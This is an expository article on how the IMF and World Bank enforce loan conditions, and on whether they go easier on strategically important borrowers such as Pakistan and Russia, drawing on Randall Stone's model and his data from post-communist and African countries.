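# Lender conditionality toward strategically important borrowers in international finance

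## How conditional lending works and who controls the lenders

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments that have run short of foreign currency, and the World Bank lends to governments for development. Both usually attach conditions to their loans, a practice economists call conditionality. The borrower promises to change certain policies, and the lender pays out the loan as the borrower keeps its promises. Both institutions date from the end of World War II and belong to their member governments. The richest members supply most of the IMF's resources, and a good deal of research suggests that the lenders are more lenient toward borrowers those members value.

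Pakistan lost access to IMF money after it tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and regained it after agreeing in 2001 to help the United States-led operation against the Taliban government of Afghanistan. The political scientist Randall Stone (2004) gives this account in *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa*, and adds that neither decision had anything to do with Pakistan's economic management, which stayed poor.

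Much evidence supports the complaint about management. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office, an in-house body that reviews the IMF's work, counted seven loan arrangements with Pakistan between 1988 and 2001. All but the last soon went off track. On average, Pakistan left a little over half of the committed money undrawn, compared with a third for all IMF borrowers. It also collected less tax as a share of its economy in 2000 than in 1988.

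The timing is less clear-cut than in Stone's account. The IMF (1999) resumed lending in January 1999, only eight months after the tests, with a payment of about $575 million. The staff report for that decision, the IMF's *Pakistan* (1998), included a request to waive missed targets. It later turned out that Pakistan had misreported its accounts. When the IMF resumed lending, it had put the 1997/98 budget deficit at 5.5 percent of GDP. In April 2000 the IMF (2000) announced a corrected figure of 7.5 percent, and Pakistan agreed to repay part of the money.

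Another loan followed, running from November 2000 to September 2001 according to The Express Tribune's chronology. The IMF (2001) called performance under it "generally good", and the State Bank of Pakistan (2002), the country's central bank, reported that Pakistan had fully implemented it, though growth remained dismal. Both had an interest in reporting success, but the Evaluation Office, which is much more critical, also exempts this loan from its criticism. "Poor throughout" is therefore too strong for the last year before the Afghan war.

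The war plausibly made Pakistan's next deal more generous. Washington waived its main sanctions on September 22 and October 17, 2001, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Pakistan's Sanction Waivers* (2001). In December the IMF approved about $1.3 billion over three years at 0.5 percent interest, while other lenders and donors prepared grants, loans and debt relief. The acting chairman of the IMF's board credited Pakistan with two years of sound management. Both economic management and wartime politics could explain the loan, and nobody can separate their effects from this case alone.

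Politics could also make the IMF stricter. *IMF used for political purposes*, an article in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn on the evaluators' findings, describes how the nuclear tests, the 1999 military coup and the misreporting turned the IMF's shareholders against Pakistan. Staff and officials then thought new support was unlikely unless the country did very well under an extremely ambitious program.

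The Pakistani case raises the general question of whether a lender will enforce its written terms against a partner it considers too important to lose. The same question applies to frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Investors, customers and governments can all write terms for such a company, but it is much less clear whether any of them would enforce those terms once they depended on it. Decades of lending records document how lenders have acted in this situation.

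### One loan, from request to resumption

A government that cannot pay for imports or service its foreign debt asks the IMF for help. IMF staff and the finance ministry negotiate a program, and the government sets out its promises in a letter of intent. Under the IMF's *Guidelines on Conditionality*, adopted in 2002 and still in force, the resulting arrangement is not an international agreement, and staff avoid contractual language in it. The IMF's main sanction against a borrower that breaks these promises is therefore to withhold the next payment.

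The promises come in several kinds, which the IMF treats differently when a borrower misses them.

| Condition | What it is | If the borrower misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Prior action | A step the borrower must take before the board approves the loan or completes a review | Approval waits |
| Performance criterion | A measurable target, such as a ceiling on government borrowing from the central bank | Payment stops unless the board grants a waiver |
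| Indicative target | A numerical marker, often used when the outlook is too uncertain for a firm target | The board weighs it at the review; no waiver needed |
| Structural benchmark | A reform, such as a plan to restructure the banks | The board weighs it at the review; no waiver needed |

Reforms could once be performance criteria too. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Structural Conditionality in IMF-Supported Programs* (2018) records that the IMF has since abolished structural performance criteria, so a government that fails to pass a promised law no longer needs a formal waiver. This may be sensible, since a law can be delayed by a month for harmless reasons, but it also makes leniency harder for outsiders to see.

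Once IMF staff and the government agree on a program and the government has taken any prior actions, the IMF's board approves it, usually by consensus rather than a vote. The borrower then receives its first installment, or tranche. Further tranches follow reviews, normally every six months, in which the board checks whether the program is on track. Sri Lanka's government and IMF staff reached agreement on one such review on April 9, 2026. In mid-May, Daily FT's *IMF says Board to consider SL review within weeks* (2026) reported that the board had yet to approve it and that the deal had required several prior actions. By May 28, according to Ada Derana's *IMF Executive Board completes Sri Lanka's combined Fifth and Sixth Reviews* (2026), the board had completed the review and released about $695 million.

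Many programs do not run so smoothly. If the borrower misses a performance criterion, the board may grant a waiver, but the Guidelines allow this only if the board is satisfied that the program will still succeed, either because the miss was minor or temporary or because the government has taken corrective action. (A separate waiver covers cases where the data needed to judge a target have not arrived, provided there is no clear evidence of a miss.) The borrower's importance is not one of the grounds for a waiver. But the test relies on a forecast of the program's success, so a board that wants to grant a waiver can usually conclude that the test is met.

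A country that misses its targets and gets no waiver stops receiving money. Stone reports that this usually happens automatically, with no discussion by the board or senior management, and cites a study by IMF researchers in which 70 percent of programs in the 1990s were interrupted for non-compliance. The board has discretion afterward, when it must approve any resumption and can soften the terms. It may require one country to meet its original targets but another only to show some improvement. Stone calls the time a country spends shut out the "punishment interval" and treats its length as the key measure of enforcement.

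A program can also lapse without anyone declaring a breach. The evaluators found that Pakistan's government usually met its budget targets up to the first review, but through ad hoc measures it could not sustain. Growth then fell short of the forecast, and the program lapsed while the government and the lender argued over how much of the shortfall was Pakistan's fault.

The World Bank lends in two main ways. A project loan pays for particular things, such as a power plant or a network of clinics, and the Bank releases money as the work proceeds. These loans carry environmental, labor and procurement standards, and the Bank can bar a contractor that cheats. A policy loan goes into the government's general budget. The government first carries out an agreed list of legal and policy changes, and the Bank then pays, often in a single installment. This resembles an IMF program made up mainly of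 prior actions. A policy loan is faster than a project loan, which makes it more useful when a friendly government needs help quickly. Once the Bank has paid, it has little leverage over the borrower except the prospect of another loan.

### Who decides

Member countries have unequal votes at both lenders. At the IMF, each member has the same small number of basic votes, plus more in proportion to its quota, a financial subscription that roughly follows the size of its economy. The Board of Governors, usually finance ministers and central bank heads, has delegated lending decisions to an Executive Board of 25 directors. According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, the five largest members (the United States, Japan, China, Germany and the United Kingdom) each have their own director. Most other members share a director with a group of countries.

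The United States held 16.50 percent of the votes at the IMF in 2024, according to the IMF's table of voting power. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* reports that a quota increase members have since negotiated would leave the American share unchanged. In April 2026 the United States held 16.05 percent of the votes in the World Bank's main lending arm and 9.56 percent in the arm that serves the poorest countries, according to the bank's *United States* page.

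These voting shares let the United States veto some IMF decisions, but not loans. Changes to the IMF's charter and certain other major decisions need 85 percent of the votes, so a member with more than 15 percent can block them alone. A loan needs only a simple majority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2022). With a sixth of the votes, the United States can neither approve nor block a loan unless other members join it. The rich countries could do either by voting together. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office noted in its study of IMF governance that a fifth of the members could muster a majority.

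The IMF's executive board rarely counts votes. In 1946 it asked its chairman to determine the "sense of the meeting", which the IMF's *Qualifiers Used in Summings Up of Executive Board Meetings* describes as an alternative to formal voting. The board also works largely from papers that management and staff prepare, so a large shareholder that wants to secure or block a loan does best to make its view known before the paper reaches the board. Staff have little reason to submit a proposal that they expect to fail, and directors from smaller countries have little reason to oppose a large shareholder over another country's program. By custom, Americans also hold the IMF's second-highest management post and the presidency of the World Bank.

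This kind of influence rarely shows up in the minutes, so most of the evidence for it is statistical. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) summarizes several studies as suggesting that the United States has considerable informal influence and that its allies tend to get more favorable programs. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office plans to evaluate "Political Economy Considerations in IMF Work", according to its *Progress Report to the IMFC* (2026).

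Formally, none of this should affect a borrower's terms. The Guidelines commit the IMF to apply its policies consistently, "with a view to maintaining the uniform treatment of members", and to approve a loan only if it is satisfied that the borrower will carry out the program. They also require staff to give due regard to each country's circumstances, domestic political objectives and record. A country with a banking crisis needs a different program from one with a drought, so uniform treatment cannot mean identical conditions. This makes favoritism difficult to prove in any single case, because some circumstance could justify almost any concession.

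### Where leniency can enter

A borrower's patron is a powerful member state that uses its influence on the borrower's behalf. It can help when the lender decides whether to lend, chooses conditions, responds to a breach, or sets its own rules. Evidence about a patron's influence at one of these points does not show whether it has influence at the others.

According to *The International Monetary Fund*, a review of quantitative studies by Steinwand and Stone (2007), the influence of the main shareholders' geopolitical preferences on who gets a loan is among the most robust findings. Steinwand and Stone are less confident about nearly everything else in this research, where statistical models contradict one another. This is partly because a country must want a loan and the IMF must agree to it, and a list of loans shows only the cases where both happened. Stone offers Turkey as an example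 of geopolitical influence. Its access to IMF loans seemed assured through the 1990s, while it helped the United States contain Iraq, and appeared to be in jeopardy after it refused to serve as a base for the 2003 invasion.

Countries aligned with Western shareholders are also more likely to receive loans with less stringent terms, according to Boston University's *Toward More Effective IMF Programs*, a policy brief written for the IMF's 2026 review of conditionality. Stringency is hard to measure, though. The number of conditions can mislead, and a demanding target is a concession if neither side expects the borrower to meet it. Pakistan's programs after 1993 aimed to raise tax revenue by 2.2 percent of GDP over three years, compared with 0.7 percent for other long-term borrowers. But Pakistan never met its revenue targets between 1988 and 2000, even after frequent downward revisions, and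 the evaluators concluded that the optimism had helped "paper over difficult policy choices" when there was strong pressure to agree on a program.

After a breach, the lender can grant a waiver, shorten the suspension or ease the conditions for resuming payments. Stone repeatedly argues that countries with strong patrons may suffer more suspensions than others, because they expect each one to be short and so break their promises more often. Counting suspensions can therefore make the IMF look strictest with the countries it treats leniently.

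A lender's board can also change a written limit that would block a loan. The IMF did this in 2010, when its criteria for very large loans would have ruled out lending to Greece. Many policy decisions need no larger majority than a loan does. A loan made after such a change complies with every rule, so a researcher looking for breaches and waivers would find nothing wrong with its approval.

The IMF has begun to address some of this, though only as a matter of making programs more realistic. Channel Africa's *IMF moves to make lending programmes more realistic, adaptable* reported that the review of conditionality the IMF's board concluded on September 14, 2026 calls for regular comparisons with a program's original targets and more systematic assessments when a program ends. Comparing results with the original targets would expose the quiet downward revisions that Pakistan received, but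 it would do little about who gets a loan.

### Why lenders do not carry out their threats

Conditions exist largely because of moral hazard, the tendency to take bigger risks when someone else will bear part of the loss. A government that knows the IMF will rescue it has less reason to balance its budget or supervise its banks. Conditions are supposed to correct this by making the rescue unpleasant and requiring the government to fix what went wrong. They work only if the government believes that breaking them will stop the lending.

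The threat to cut off a borrower that breaches its loan conditions is hard to make credible because of time inconsistency, meaning that a threat worth making in advance may not be worth carrying out later. Before the loan, every major shareholder wants the IMF to be strict, since strictness discourages reckless policy everywhere and does them no immediate harm. After a breach, cutting off the particular country involved might bring down a friendly government or deepen a crisis next door to an ally. Firmness would improve the IMF's reputation with future borrowers, but that benefit is spread over many years and countries, while the damage is immediate and falls on someone the shareholder cares about. So the shareholder asks for an exception, which may be justified in that case, and the borrower can foresee this before it signs.

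Punishing a borrower has greater drawbacks for the lender when the borrower is important, but the value of a reputation for enforcing conditions stays the same. Stone developed a formal model of this problem and tested it first on the post-communist countries. In the model, the lender ends up treating important and ordinary borrowers differently, even though it would rather bind itself to treat them alike. A borrower can be important without being large. For example, a poor country gains leverage for as long as a major donor wants to launch a peacekeeping mission across its border.

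In a competing account from 1986, the economist Roland Vaubel blamed lenient enforcement on the IMF's staff and management rather than on patron governments. He argued that an institution that lends more can justify a bigger budget, and that the governments funding the IMF would prefer strictness but cannot watch closely enough to get it. If Vaubel is right, enforcement should be toughest in important countries, where these governments pay the most attention, whereas Stone's account implies it should be weakest there. Vaubel's diagnosis also calls for closer government oversight and less discretion for the IMF, while Stone's calls for keeping those same governments further away from it.

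## Russia and Poland in the 1990s

After communist rule ended in Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union broke up, Western governments chose the IMF as the main channel for their aid to the region. The IMF eventually signed loan agreements with every country there except Serbia and Turkmenistan. These borrowers had similar problems and dealt with the same lender in the same decade, but a few mattered much more to the United States than the rest. Comparing them can therefore help show whether the IMF favored important borrowers. In *Lending Credibility*, Stone (2002) tested his model of IMF enforcement on these countries.

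Most of the IMF programs aimed to reduce inflation. Prices jumped when governments abolished price controls, and many governments then kept inflation going by subsidizing state-owned firms. The IMF wanted them to stop, but a government that sincerely agreed could still decide to spend the money as an election approached.

### Why important borrowers get more punishments but shorter ones

In each round of Stone's model, foreign investors first decide whether to invest in each country. Each government then learns how tempted it is to break its promises in that round and decides whether to keep them. Finally, the IMF sees what each government did and decides whether to pay the next tranche.

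The temptation to cheat changes at random from round to round, and only the government knows how strong it is. If the temptation were constant, a government would either always comply or always cheat, but real governments sometimes comply and sometimes cheat. Stone also found that few governments had negotiated in bad faith. Much more often, a government's political situation had changed in ways it had not foreseen.

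The IMF has more to lose from withholding money when the country is important, but the reputation it protects by doing so is equally valuable in every case. If it once failed to carry out an expected punishment, against any country, every borrower would conclude that it lends even to those that break its conditions.

This example uses invented numbers and is much simpler than the model. Suppose a reputation for firmness is worth 12 to the lender. The lender loses 1 for each month it withholds money from a minor borrower and 4 for each month it withholds money from a major one. It will carry out a punishment only if its total loss is no more than 12, so it can credibly threaten to withhold money for up to 12 months from the minor borrower and 3 months from the major one. Either borrower loses 1 for each month without money, and the temptation to defect (break the agreement) is spread evenly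 between 0 and 15. A borrower defects whenever the temptation exceeds its loss from the punishment.

| Illustrative example | Minor borrower | Major borrower |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the lender of one month's punishment | 1 | 4 |
| Longest credible punishment | 12 months | 3 months |
| Chance that the borrower defects | 20% | 80% |
| Average time without money (chance × length) | 2.4 months | 2.4 months |
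| Average cost to the lender | 2.4 | 9.6 |

The lender suspends the major borrower four times as often, but for a quarter as long each time. With these numbers, both borrowers spend the same total time without money, so a researcher who compared only those totals would find no favoritism.

The lender would get far more compliance at the same average cost if it could bind itself to punish the major borrower for 12 months too. That borrower would then defect only 20 percent of the time, and the average cost of punishing it would still be 9.6 (a 20 percent chance of 12 months at 4 each). But once the borrower had actually defected, the lender would back down rather than bear a cost of 48 to protect a reputation worth 12, which is the time inconsistency problem. Punishing major borrowers rarely but harshly would fail for the same reason.

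In the full model, the length of a punishment depends on what the IMF requires before it resumes lending. An ordinary country must return to its original targets, which takes at least two rounds of good behavior, while a strategically important country must only make the improvement the IMF asks for, which takes one round. Investors also stay away for a while after a breach, which adds to the penalty for both. A government that has just broken its promises therefore has less to lose by breaking them again.

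Some borrowers are so important that the IMF cannot credibly punish them even briefly. In the example, the lender would lose more than 12 by punishing such a country for a single month. The prediction of frequent, mild punishment therefore applies only to important countries that the IMF can still credibly punish.

The model depends on everyone agreeing about which class each borrower belongs to. If Bulgarians took leniency toward Russia as a sign that they could expect the same, the IMF's reputation would collapse. Stone thinks they understood the difference, and "Bulgaria is not Russia" is a phrase from his interviews there. He acknowledges that he derived the model's main features from Russia's dealings with the IMF between 1992 and 1996, so those years can illustrate the model, but any test of it has to come from the later Russian record or the other countries.

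### Russia's loans

Russia emerged from the Soviet Union with about $66 billion in foreign debt and little more than $2 billion in gold and foreign currency, according to *Russia*, a chapter of the IMF's official history. It also had the Soviet nuclear arsenal. The Group of Seven (G7) large, rich democracies wanted Russia and the IMF to reach an agreement before the G7 summit in July 1992. Michel Camdessus, the IMF's managing director, had said publicly that an inadequate agreement made for the summit's sake would do Russia a disservice, but he flew to Moscow, accepted a compromise without the energy price increases his staff had been demanding, and arrived at the summit with a deal on its opening day.

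The first loan, of about $1 billion, followed in August. The IMF trusted the program so little that it attached a rule effectively forbidding Russia to spend the money. By October the program was hopelessly off track, and Russia drew the full amount by the end of the year despite IMF warnings. Two more loans, of $1.5 billion each, came in 1993 and 1994 from a new facility with looser standards. In the second half of 1994 the budget deficit was about 50 percent over target, and on October 11 the ruble lost 21 percent of its value in a day.

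That frightened the Russian government into better behavior. In April 1995 the IMF approved $6.8 billion, with monthly instead of quarterly checks, and Russia met all the conditions with only minor delays. *Russia and the Rest* (Stone 1999) counts eight agreements since 1992, of which Russia fully implemented one, presumably this one.

The IMF negotiated its next loan to Russia before the election of summer 1996, in which President Boris Yeltsin's main rival was the leader of the Communist Party. In January, during the negotiations, President Bill Clinton said publicly that the loan should go through. According to the IMF's own history, the staff pressed for improvements although both sides knew the IMF "would approve whatever policies eventually emerged". On March 26 the board approved about $10 billion over three years without a dissenting vote. Western governments then rescheduled $40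 billion of Soviet-era debt on the basis of the loan, and Yeltsin won the election.

The program's main condition was a minimum level of federal tax revenue each quarter, which the IMF had never required before. Russia could not or would not collect the taxes. The IMF repeatedly stopped paying, then resumed after accepting some sign of progress.

| Payments stopped | Payments resumed | What Russia had offered by then |
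|---|---|---|
| July 1996 | Before November 1996 | Modest signs of progress |
| November 1996 | December 13, 1996 | Assurances from the prime minister; the board waived missed targets for the deficit, taxes and reserves |
| March 1997 | May 16, 1997 | Agreement to a lower revenue target, 8.3 percent of GDP instead of 10.5 |
| Fall 1997 | January 8, 1998 | A crackdown on tax debtors that the largest still escaped |
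| After the January 1998 payment | June 25, 1998 | Action against some tax evaders and a promise to pursue the rest |

Russia's treatment looks very much like what the model predicts for an important borrower. None of the five interruptions in about two years lasted longer than six months, and Russia never had to return to its original targets to end one. Three of the five fall wholly after 1996, so they count as a genuine test of the model.

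Because of the interruptions, Russia had received a little under two-thirds of the loan by June 1998. Under the schedule that the IMF (1996) announced with the loan, which paid out most in the first year, it was due about four-fifths by then. In July 1998, however, the IMF almost doubled the size of the loan.

By then a financial crisis had spread from Asia. The Russian government had been funding its deficit by selling short-term treasury bills, many of them to foreigners, and investors were demanding ever higher interest to hold them. On July 13, 1998, the IMF announced a rescue package of $22.6 billion for 1998 and 1999, mostly its own money, with the rest from the World Bank and Japan. Three days later the Russian parliament refused to pass the tax increases the program depended on, and Yeltsin tried to impose them by decree. Directors from five countries (Australia, Belgium, Canada,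 Italy and Japan) wanted to wait until parliament had acted. The board met on July 20 and approved the loan anyway, with no votes against and no abstentions. Its only concession to these directors was to cut the first payment from $5.6 billion to $4.8 billion.

Few of those involved seem to have expected the program to work. Robert Rubin, then US Treasury secretary, later wrote that he had thought it more likely to fail than succeed. But he considered instability in Russia so dangerous to the United States that "a small chance of success was worth a high risk of failure". That may have been a reasonable bet in July 1998, but a borrower that expects lenders to reason this way has less incentive to collect its taxes.

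Russia spent nearly all the money within weeks, mostly defending the ruble. On August 17 it defaulted on its treasury bills and let the currency fall. Stone considers both the June payment and the July package questionable, because Russia had already missed its targets and had committed to very little. He thinks that if the IMF deserves criticism, it is for being too soft.

Investors may have drawn the same lesson as the government. *Russia and the IMF*, an article in the journal Demokratizatsiya, suggests that many of them held on to Russian debt because they expected another bailout. Some apparently thought that Russia's importance would get them repaid. Stone's model does not capture this, because its investors know that an important borrower will break its promises more often, and they charge it more.

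After the default, the IMF finally held firm. Camdessus suggested that more lending might be needed, but the G7 governments unanimously refused. In September a Russian deputy prime minister threatened to default on more debt unless the IMF accepted Russia's policies. IMF officials called this blackmail, and he resigned the next day. Talks failed again in November. Outside auditors then found that the central bank had overstated its reserves in 1996, which made Russia appear to meet IMF conditions that it had not met. They found no evidence for a rumor that officials had stolen the July 1998 money.

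In July 1999, a year after its last payment to Russia, the IMF approved a new loan of about $4.5 billion, but it paid only the first installment of roughly $640 million. A year was a long suspension for a borrower that was supposed to be too important to cut off. Russia's patrons had most likely changed their minds about leniency. The default it was meant to prevent had already happened, so they had less to lose by being strict. The model treats each country's importance as fixed, but a patron's willingness to protect a borrower can evidently end.

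### Poland's long suspension

Poland began its reforms earlier than Russia and moved faster. At the start of 1990 its finance minister, Leszek Balcerowicz, freed most prices and cut subsidies, supported by an IMF loan. In April 1991 the IMF approved a larger loan over three years. But a deep recession had wiped out the profits of state firms, which supplied much of the government's tax revenue, and the budget deficit soon exceeded the program's limit. The IMF stopped paying that year and did not lend to Poland again until it approved a new program in March 1993.

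Poland, the success story, had a longer interruption in IMF lending than any Russia suffered. Stone's model predicts this for an ordinary borrower, and he argues that the IMF had startling influence over smaller countries such as Poland and Bulgaria.

Poland was not a typical borrower, however. In 1991 Western governments agreed to halve the debt it owed them, which was unusually generous. They reduced the debt in stages and made the last stage conditional on Poland's keeping to an IMF program, so their generosity gave Poland a reason to comply. Western governments also tied Russia's debt relief to its IMF program, but Russia could expect them to press the IMF to keep that program alive.

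The timing also makes it unclear how much the IMF mattered. Stone notes that Poland's economy began growing again in 1992, during the suspension. Since the recovery began without the IMF's money, Poland may not have needed its discipline either. On the other hand, parties descended from the old communist regime won the September 1993 election on public anger at austerity, yet their government stuck to the program and collected the last of the debt relief in 1994. The prospect of that relief may have kept them to the program, or Polish politicians of all parties may have accepted the reforms by then.

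### The other post-communist countries

Two countries are too few to settle this, so Stone and his research assistants assembled monthly economic and political data on 26 post-communist countries over the 1990s. Monthly data help show whether a government changed its policy before or after the IMF acted. Stone measured a country's importance by its size and the amount of American aid it received, and tested whether these predicted how long the IMF withheld loans after the country broke its loan conditions.

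Large countries and heavy recipients of American aid had shorter punishments and followed more inflationary policies. As Stone (2000) explains in *Reforming the IMF*, he connected these two findings by estimating how likely the IMF was to punish each country for breaching its loan conditions, and for how long, and then comparing the estimates with what governments did. Where punishment was less likely or shorter, budget deficits were larger, the central bank lent more, inflation was higher, and the currency lost value faster. These results account for the government's left- or right-wing orientation, divisions within its coalition, its support in parliament, and the timing of elections.

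Stone estimated that going from a country the size of Slovakia to one the size of Russia raised inflation more than replacing a strongly pro-market government with a far-left one did. His examples of the two extremes are Balcerowicz and Gennady Zyuganov, the Communist who lost to Yeltsin.

Size is a crude measure of political favor, because a large country may have higher inflation for many other reasons, such as powerful regional governors or a huge arms industry, and a statistical analysis cannot account for all of them. American aid is a better measure, but if donors give most to the countries with the hardest problems, aid might predict lenient treatment only because the IMF makes reasonable allowances for hard cases. However, Stone reports that enforcement varied with American aid but not with aid from other countries. Other donors presumably also gave to countries in difficulty, so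 their aid should have predicted leniency too if difficulty were the explanation.

The findings on how often the IMF punished favored countries are harder to interpret. In 2000 Stone wrote that large countries and those with more American aid were less likely to lose their credit if they broke their conditions. In 2004 he wrote that the IMF had suspended the programs of aid recipients more frequently. Both can be true, because a country that breaks its conditions eight times and is suspended for four of those breaches has more suspensions than a country that breaks them twice and is suspended both times. But the 2000 finding does not quite fit the model, in which the IMF punishes important countries for every breach, though only briefly. In practice it seems to have left some breaches unpunished.

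### Could Russia have complied?

A rival explanation has little to do with patrons. The Russian state may have been too weak to do what it had promised, while Poland had a working government that wanted reform anyway. If so, stricter enforcement would have changed only the date of Russia's default.

Odling-Smee (2006), in *The IMF and Russia in the 1990s*, names the weakness of the Russian state and the lack of agreement on reform among Russia's leaders as the two most important reasons why reform went badly. He headed the IMF department that dealt with Russia, so he knew the details but also had some interest in finding the fault in Moscow. In his account, the government had relied on the Communist Party to carry out its orders, and nothing replaced the party. Regional governors openly defied the central government. The oligarchs, a small group of businessmen who had helped to pay for Yeltsin's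 reelection, privately negotiated how much tax they would pay, and other businessmen copied them.

Stone replies that Russia was a fairly average post-communist country, since all of them had corruption, loss-making state firms and shrinking tax revenue. The Russian state was much weaker than the Soviet state had been, but it still governed its territory better than most governments in the world, and Argentina had recovered from a steeper fall in tax revenue in the 1980s. Russia differed from the other post-communist countries in its importance to the United States.

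The successful program of 1995 supports his argument less than it first seems to. The Russian government met its targets every month for most of the year, so it was not helpless, but it did this largely by refusing to spend money that parliament had voted. By the end of the year, the finance ministry unit in charge of this was almost "out of breath". Withholding spending takes only a decree, whereas a working tax system needs laws from parliament and officials who will enforce them against powerful people. Some of the IMF's demands were also unreasonable. In early 1998 it insisted on federal tax revenue of 11 percent of GDP, which its own chief negotiator later admitted was unrealistic.

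The weak-state explanation is less convincing for the largest tax debtors. The government controlled the pipelines through which oil companies exported, and could have shut out those that did not pay. Camdessus demanded this in late 1997. At least one leading reformer thought that outside pressure would work. In November 1996 Yegor Gaidar, who had run the first reform government, telephoned Stanley Fischer, the IMF's second-in-command, and asked him to press Russia's leaders harder on the budget. Otherwise, he warned, "everything will blow up in one-and-a-half years". The crisis came in August 1998, about three months later than he had predicted. On the evening of Gaidar's call, Camdessus was in Paris with the Russian prime minister, who, over a dinner in the Eiffel Tower that lasted half the night, persuaded him to resume the loan.

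Odling-Smee himself concedes that a tougher line on the budget between 1996 and 1998 might have produced a better outcome, and that the G7's concerns weakened the IMF. The two explanations are therefore partly compatible. A weak state made compliance hard for Russia's leaders, and lenient enforcement meant that they seldom had to comply. Nobody can say how much each contributed, because the IMF never tried a long suspension before the crisis. The economy stabilized after 1999 with very little new IMF money, but higher oil prices and a cheaper ruble would have helped any government.

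Poland probably wanted reform regardless of IMF pressure, and so did some Russians. Vladimir Mau, a Russian reformer quoted by Odling-Smee, wrote that a good part of the IMF's conditions came from Moscow. *Political Conditionalities* (2026), an article based on IMF archives and interviews with participants, also disputes the common belief that the IMF imposed "shock therapy" on Russia. Reformers in both countries had domestic opponents, and an IMF threat could help them only if those opponents believed it. Polish politicians had more reason to believe it, because the IMF had withheld lending from Poland for well over a year but had resumed lending to Russia every few months.

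Even so, Stone thinks the IMF did some good in Russia. Inflation was lower with its programs than it would have been without them, and Russian officials told him that policy would otherwise have been even worse. He advises using the brief period before a loan is signed, when even a very important borrower has to make concessions, to ask for changes that are hard to reverse. In 1993, as Stone describes, the IMF helped broker the first meaningful limits on lending by Russia's central bank. Russia broke many of its other promises that summer, but the limits survived.

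## Suspended IMF programs in Africa, 1990–2000

In 2004 Stone published a second test of his model, this time on borrowers far less important than Russia, using monthly data on 53 African countries from 1990 to 2000. Most of these countries had small economies, and Stone writes that the United States perceived no vital interests on the continent. If patrons could get suspensions shortened even there, Russia's treatment was probably not peculiar to a nuclear power in crisis.

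Africa was also where IMF lending seemed to achieve least. Thirty-five African countries had spent a combined 205 years in IMF programs since 1990, yet 14 African countries had lower real income per person in 2000 than in 1980. Some critics blamed the IMF's conditions and wanted different ones. Others found the conditions reasonable but objected that the IMF kept lending to countries that ignored them. Choosing between these views requires knowing whether the IMF enforced its conditions and against which countries.

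### How Stone measured punishment

Stone inferred program suspensions mainly from records of the IMF's loan payments. He divided each country's history into periods of good standing, when the country could draw IMF money, and periods of bad standing, when it could not. The periods of bad standing are the punishment intervals in his model.

This coding has some weaknesses. In *Unimplementable by design?*, Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis (2021) rejected payment records as a measure of compliance because a country whose economy has improved may not need the money. They used the dates of IMF reviews instead, and counted a program as interrupted if a review was more than 90 or 180 days late, depending on the type of loan. In at least part of Stone's article, bad standing also includes months when a country had no IMF program at all, so a government that had lost interest in borrowing could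 be mistaken for one under a long punishment.

Stone used a duration model, which medical researchers use to study how long patients survive, to find out what made suspensions longer or shorter. The model estimates the hazard, which is the chance that a suspension ends in a given month if it has lasted until then. If the IMF suspends 100 countries, and 10 regain access in the first month and 9 of the remaining 90 in the second, the hazard is 10 percent in both months. A steady hazard of about 4 percent a month produces suspensions that last 24 months on average, while one of about 17 percent produces suspensions that average 6 months.

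Unlike a simple average, a duration model can include suspensions that were still under way when the data ended. It can also account for changes during a suspension, such as a recovery in the country's currency reserves. Stone estimated each factor's effect on losing good standing separately from its effect on regaining it.

Many of the economic figures were missing. Stone estimated them statistically ten times, which produced ten slightly different versions of the data, and widened his margins of error to reflect the differences.

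He measured a country's ties to possible patrons in several ways:

- **Foreign aid.** Stone treats aid as an investment in a government that the donor values, whatever the reason.
- **The CFA franc zone.** Its 14 members, mostly former French colonies, shared a currency that France guaranteed, and kept their reserves at the French Treasury. France had military agreements with most of them.
- **The Commonwealth.** This is a loose association built around Britain and its former colonies.
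- **Votes in the United Nations General Assembly.** Stone calculated how closely each country's votes matched those of the United States and France. He assumed that patrons cared little about the votes themselves, which made them an honest sign of a country's foreign policy.

### How much a patron was worth

Four of these ties went with clearly shorter suspensions. The last column of the table follows from Stone's coefficients.

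| Tie to a patron | Best estimate of its effect | Range at 95 percent confidence | Monthly chance of regaining access |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aid, from the lowest level in Africa to the highest | Suspension falls from almost 24 months to under 6 | At least 4.7 months shorter | About 4 times as high |
| Membership in the CFA franc zone | Almost 17 months shorter | At least 6 months shorter | About 4 times as high |
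| Membership in the Commonwealth | About a year shorter | Two weeks to two years shorter | More than twice as high |
| Voting like France, from least to most | Not stated in months | More than 7 months shorter | More than 5 times as high |

These estimates are large but very imprecise. Commonwealth membership could matter only slightly, or enough to determine whether a suspension is brief or ruinous.

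The fourfold difference for American aid is also a comparison with Egypt, which received about $2 billion a year from the United States in the early 1990s, while the average country in Stone's data received $32 million. On those figures, four years of aid to Egypt made up roughly two-fifths of all the American aid in the data, and Stone reports no estimate that excludes Egypt. For other countries the effect was modest. An extra $100 million a year, which would be a large increase for most African countries, raised the monthly chance of regaining access by only about 5 percent, enough to shorten a two-year suspension by little more than a month.

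A country's size, as measured by its IMF quota, did not predict the length of its suspensions, which suggests that American aid was not simply a proxy for size. In the post-communist countries, by contrast, large borrowers got shorter suspensions. Aid from France, aid from Britain, the combined aid of rich countries other than the United States, and trade had no significant effect. Countries that voted with the United States got no detectable benefit, and the estimate pointed toward longer suspensions.

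The result for French aid is awkward, because France was the largest single donor to Africa and, by Stone's account, had the most active foreign economic policy there. Stone suggests that France rewarded loyalty in foreign policy and membership in the franc zone, while the United States had more varied aims, which its aid budget reflects better. That is plausible, but he could have explained the opposite result just as easily. He also tried at least a dozen measures of influence, and testing that many will sometimes produce an effect by chance. Chance would rarely produce four effects, however, and the evidence for the franc zone is much too strong to be explained that way.

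The franc zone might have shortened suspensions for reasons unrelated to French lobbying. Members gave up control of their monetary policy, which could have made it easier for them to return to their IMF targets. Stone answers that disciplined countries should also have stayed in good standing longer, but members of the zone did not. He adds that France tolerated a good deal of indiscipline among them. The members also devalued their common currency in 1994, which may have ended several suspensions at about the same time. The zone's fourteen countries therefore provide less evidence than fourteen countries with separate currencies would.

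### Economics decided when, politics decided how long

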